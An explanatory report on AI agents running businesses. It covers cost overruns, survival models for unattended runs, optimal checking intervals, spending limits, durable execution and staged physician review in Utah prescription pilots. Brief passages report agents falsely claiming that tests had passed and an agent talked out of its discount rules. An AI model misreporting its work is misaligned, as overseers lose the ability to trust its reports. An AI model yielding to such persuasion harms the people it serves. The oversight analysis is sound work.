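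The seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on purchases. MMM-Bench leaves out computing costs, so its businesses lost more than the table shows.

### Human help and missing comparisons

None of the real businesses ran on an agent's decisions alone. People stack the shelves, make the coffee and deal with emergencies. According to Fortune (2026), they are formally employed by Andon Labs, not by the agent, and have guaranteed pay. This protects the workers, but it also means the results come from an agent working with people who can correct it. Nobody has published how often they corrected it or how much the corrections saved.

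Andon Labs ran or helped to run every real business described here except those of Bottleneck Labs, so the cases share much of their software and many choices about what to report. The company also has a commercial interest, because in September 2026 it opened Pion, its platform for businesses run by agents, to a waiting list of outside users. MMM-Bench ran on that platform. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing. Andon Labs' founders told Good Morning America that they want to measure failures that later models should avoid. Fifteen losses out of fifteen are a poor advertisement for the platform, and Bottleneck Labs' similar result makes it less likely that Andon Labs' methods alone produced them. But amusing failures also attract attention, and news reports probably over-represent them compared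 with days when the orders were correct.

The largest gap in the evidence is that few human operators were tested under the same conditions. Only the simulations included any, with one person in Vending-Bench and three in MerchantBench. No person ran a shop on the same street with the same $100,000, or tried to start a business from nothing in 77 hours. Without such a comparison, an agent's loss doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

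## How long an agent can be left unattended

An *unattended run* is a period in which an agent acts without a person checking its work. A shop owner can roughly estimate how long such a run should last from how often the environment changes and what share of those changes the agent handles.

### A simple survival model

Suppose disruptive changes, such as a supplier's new order form, arrive at random at an average rate of m a day. The agent recovers from each one with probability r. Otherwise, it fails and stays in that condition until a person steps in. Unrecovered failures then arrive at a rate of m(1 − r) a day, and the chance that none has occurred by day t is

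exp(−m(1 − r)t).

If the environment changes once every two days and the agent recovers from 80% of changes, the failure rate is 0.1 a day. Half of runs fail within about seven days, and only 5% last 30 days. The agent must recover from 99.3% of changes to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 days, and from 99.9% to have the same chance of lasting 180 days.

The AGNI experiments give a rough idea of real recovery rates. GPT-5.5 kept 77% to 90% of its original success rate after a change, depending on the set of tasks. With one such change every two days, half of runs would fail within 6 to 14 days, though ordinary changes may do less harm than AGNI's.

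In the model, changes arrive independently, but in practice one website redesign might cause five problems at once. If changes come in groups of five every ten days on average, the agent survives a group 33% of the time, and the median run lasts about ten days instead of seven.

### The half-life of a task

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposes a similar model for single tasks, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life. If it completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, it would complete a quarter of those that take 24 hours. High reliability requires much shorter tasks, since the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

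An agent would fail at a constant rate if its task were a long series of steps and it had to get every one right. Ord found that a constant-rate model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, and took this as a sign that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

The half-life is measured in the time a person would need to do the work, not calendar time. If a shop's daily work would take a person two hours, an agent with a 12-hour half-life would have about a 45% chance of getting through a week without failing. That comparison is strict, because a shop can survive many errors that would fail a test.

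### Whether the failure rate stays constant

METR's data contained an early sign that the failure rate might not be constant. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be only a quarter to a sixth as long.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate in February 2026 after a new analysis of the data. That analysis used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

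0.5^((t/T)^k),

where T is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Assumption | Task length for 99% success | Task length for 90% success | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
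| Constant rate (k = 1) | 10 minutes | 1.8 hours | 6% |
| Falling rate (k = 0.6) | 37 seconds | 31 minutes | 20% |

METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and predicts that agents can complete tasks about 20 times as long with a 99% success rate. Ord therefore calls time horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that reliability.

The average failure rate can also fall without any agent becoming more reliable as it works. Suppose agents fail at a rate of 2% a day in half of all shops and 18% a day in the other half. The average starts at 10% but drops to about 2% after 30 days, because nearly all the surviving runs are in the easier shops. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences between tasks can produce the same effect in time-horizon data. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with a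 failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within every task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the success rate on tasks twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, that chance should match the success rate on tasks less than twice as long. In METR's data, Zhao found matching lengths clearly below double for several of the strongest models and clearly above double for none. However, the result disappeared for the strongest models in the newer data set when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

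This reasoning assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in 72% when the same steps began a chain of 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop. When Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

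Other experiments found that success can fall faster than a constant failure rate predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four kinds of artificial task. In one, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts with eight links. With 16 links, a constant failure rate would give about 75%, but the model succeeded in 13%.

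Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered from an error, so later averages included more runs that had already gone wrong. Accuracy would therefore have fallen even if the chance of a first mistake had stayed constant.

An agent that corrects its own errors has a lower failure rate, but the rate changes over time only if the agent gets better or worse at correcting them. If the environment changed every two days and the agent's recovery rate rose steadily from 80% to 98% over 30 days, 19% of runs would last the month, compared with 5% if recovery stayed at 80%. Outdated notes could make recovery worse over time, although the best models in Vending-Bench 2 showed no such decline.

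For a shop, a constant failure rate is a reasonable first assumption, but the owner should keep updating the estimate. A month without failures is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that fails on average once every ten days still has a 5% chance of going a month without a failure.

### How often to check

The survival model gives the chance of failure, but the right checking interval also depends on what checks and failures cost. Suppose a check costs c, failures arrive at rate f a day, and each costs h a day until someone finds it. If the owner checks every T days:

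1. Checks cost c/T a day.
2. A failure occurs, on average, halfway between two checks, so it lasts about T/2 days and costs hT/2.
3. Failures therefore cost about fhT/2 a day, and the total is c/T + fhT/2.
4. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + fh/2, equals zero, which gives

best T = √(2c/(fh)).

If a check costs $20, an agent fails 0.1 times a day on average, and each failure costs $50 a day until the next check, the best interval between checks is √8, or about 2.8 days. The formula assumes that failures between two checks are unlikely. A calculation in which a failed agent stays failed until the next check gives a slightly longer interval, 3.1 days.

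Checking every 2.8 days costs about $13.50 a day in checks and losses combined, compared with about $22 for daily checks and $17 for weekly ones. The owner doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely, because the best interval is inversely proportional to its square root. An estimate four times too low doubles the interval but raises the cost by at most about a quarter.

Checks that miss failures need to be more frequent. If each check finds only half of the existing failures, the average failure lasts one and a half intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval falls to 1.6 days. More frequent checks can't find a problem that hasn't left any evidence yet, such as faulty goods that customers will return in three weeks.

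### Harm that a later check cannot undo

Checking on an agent limits how long a failure lasts, so it does nothing about harm that happens instantly. If an agent makes an irreversible mistake once every 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one in 180 days is about 16%, whether the owner checks every hour or every month.

One remedy is to require approval before the agent acts. Suppose one in 2,000 payments to new suppliers is fraudulent and costs the shop $20,000. The expected loss is $10 per payment, so a $5 review is worthwhile if it catches more than half of the frauds. The same review would be a waste on a routine $30 order. Approval also slows the agent down, which is another reason to reserve it for rare, serious actions.

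The other remedy is a hard limit. If the agent's card allows $200 a day and someone checks every three days, the agent can spend at most $600 between checks. The bank, or software outside the agent's control, should enforce the limit, because people may talk an agent out of a rule that exists only in its instructions, as happened with discounts in Anthropic's office shop. A spending limit doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as sending a customer's details to a stranger.

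### Measures for runs that last weeks

Much of a long run is spent waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. For a single order, a manager may take two days to approve the best quote, and the goods may arrive three weeks after that. Meanwhile, the agent's program may restart, messages may go missing or arrive twice, and the supplier may raise the price.

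*Durable execution* handles restarts by recording the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. Without this, an agent that crashed in the third week might order the parts again.

Prakash warns that a durable run isn't necessarily a correct one. If an order goes through but the confirmation is lost, a program that retries will order twice. The agent can avoid this by checking the supplier's list of open orders before retrying, or by giving each order a unique number so that the supplier can reject a repeat. A saved record also preserves any mistakes in it. In Zhao's experiment, the model restarted from a midpoint known to be correct, and a wrong value would have spoiled the remaining steps.

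Each of the usual measures addresses a different cause of failure:

| Measure | Cause it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck facts just before acting | The world changed after the agent last looked | Facts that nobody thought to check |
| Confirm that an action took effect | The agent can't see the outcome directly | Outcomes that take weeks to appear |
| Limit spending | Poor judgement or manipulation | Harm that costs no money |
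| Take reversible steps first | The agent can't predict the consequences | Effects on other people before the agent reverses the step |
| Save progress | Crashes and lost context | Mistakes in the saved record |
| Ask a person when evidence conflicts | Hidden facts that the agent can't resolve | Conflicts that the agent doesn't notice |
| Retest after updates | The model or its tools behave differently | Updates that nobody announces |

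The stock-ordering agent rechecks by asking for the price again after the two-day wait. If the manager approved $500 and the part now costs $700, the agent needs a new approval. A small trial order is a more reversible first step, since it reveals a bad supplier at a fraction of the cost of a full order.

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a working system that uses several of these measures. Coding agents start up five times a day and work on eight software projects. They can propose changes but can't approve or merge them. A second model reviews each proposal without seeing the agent's reasoning, because a model that reviews its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself. When a decision belongs to Holloran, the agents add a question to a file instead of guessing.

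In one November run, the agents proposed 36 changes, and Holloran merged 33 within a few hours. Agents sometimes reported that tests had passed when the project's automatic checks showed otherwise, so Holloran doesn't accept their reports as proof. Over five months, the agents wrote 98 notes on lessons learned, some of which correct earlier notes. This is one programmer's account, without a comparison system, and a person still approves every change. It shows that agents can do useful work for months with frequent approvals, but not that they can be left alone for that long.

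Companies also keep people in charge of important decisions. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that engineers at Duke Energy review the grid-planning simulations that agents run and make the decisions themselves. Lyft sends cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't prescribe every step an agent takes. A fixed script might prevent the agent from handling situations its developers hadn't foreseen. Lorica cautions that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

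### Staged oversight in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah relaxes oversight as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state allowed a system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

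1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample every week.

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient. The later reviews help people find mistakes sooner, but a weekly sample may miss an isolated one. The hard limits are therefore important. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company for 12 months to the activities in its proposal and requires signed, written approval for any change to them.

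A similar pilot, run by the company Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions and sets explicit conditions for advancing to the next stage. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The system must hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects, for example, suicidal thoughts or pregnancy. Even with a 250-case review, a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first stage about 13% of the time.

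In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board found such safeguards insufficient and signed a letter calling for the suspension of an earlier prescription-renewal pilot by the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal in the first phase. That answers concerns about the first phase but not about later phases, when the system acts before anyone checks.

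An agent's early results are evidence only of how it performs under similar conditions. If physicians find no serious error among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true error rate for similar patients is probably below 3%. But a skin condition that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing among them. Doctronic's pilot partly allows for this. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, clinicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a good record with blood-pressure tablets doesn't exempt asthma medicines from review. A new version of the model would need its own review, because the first 100 approvals apply only to the version that the physicians reviewed.
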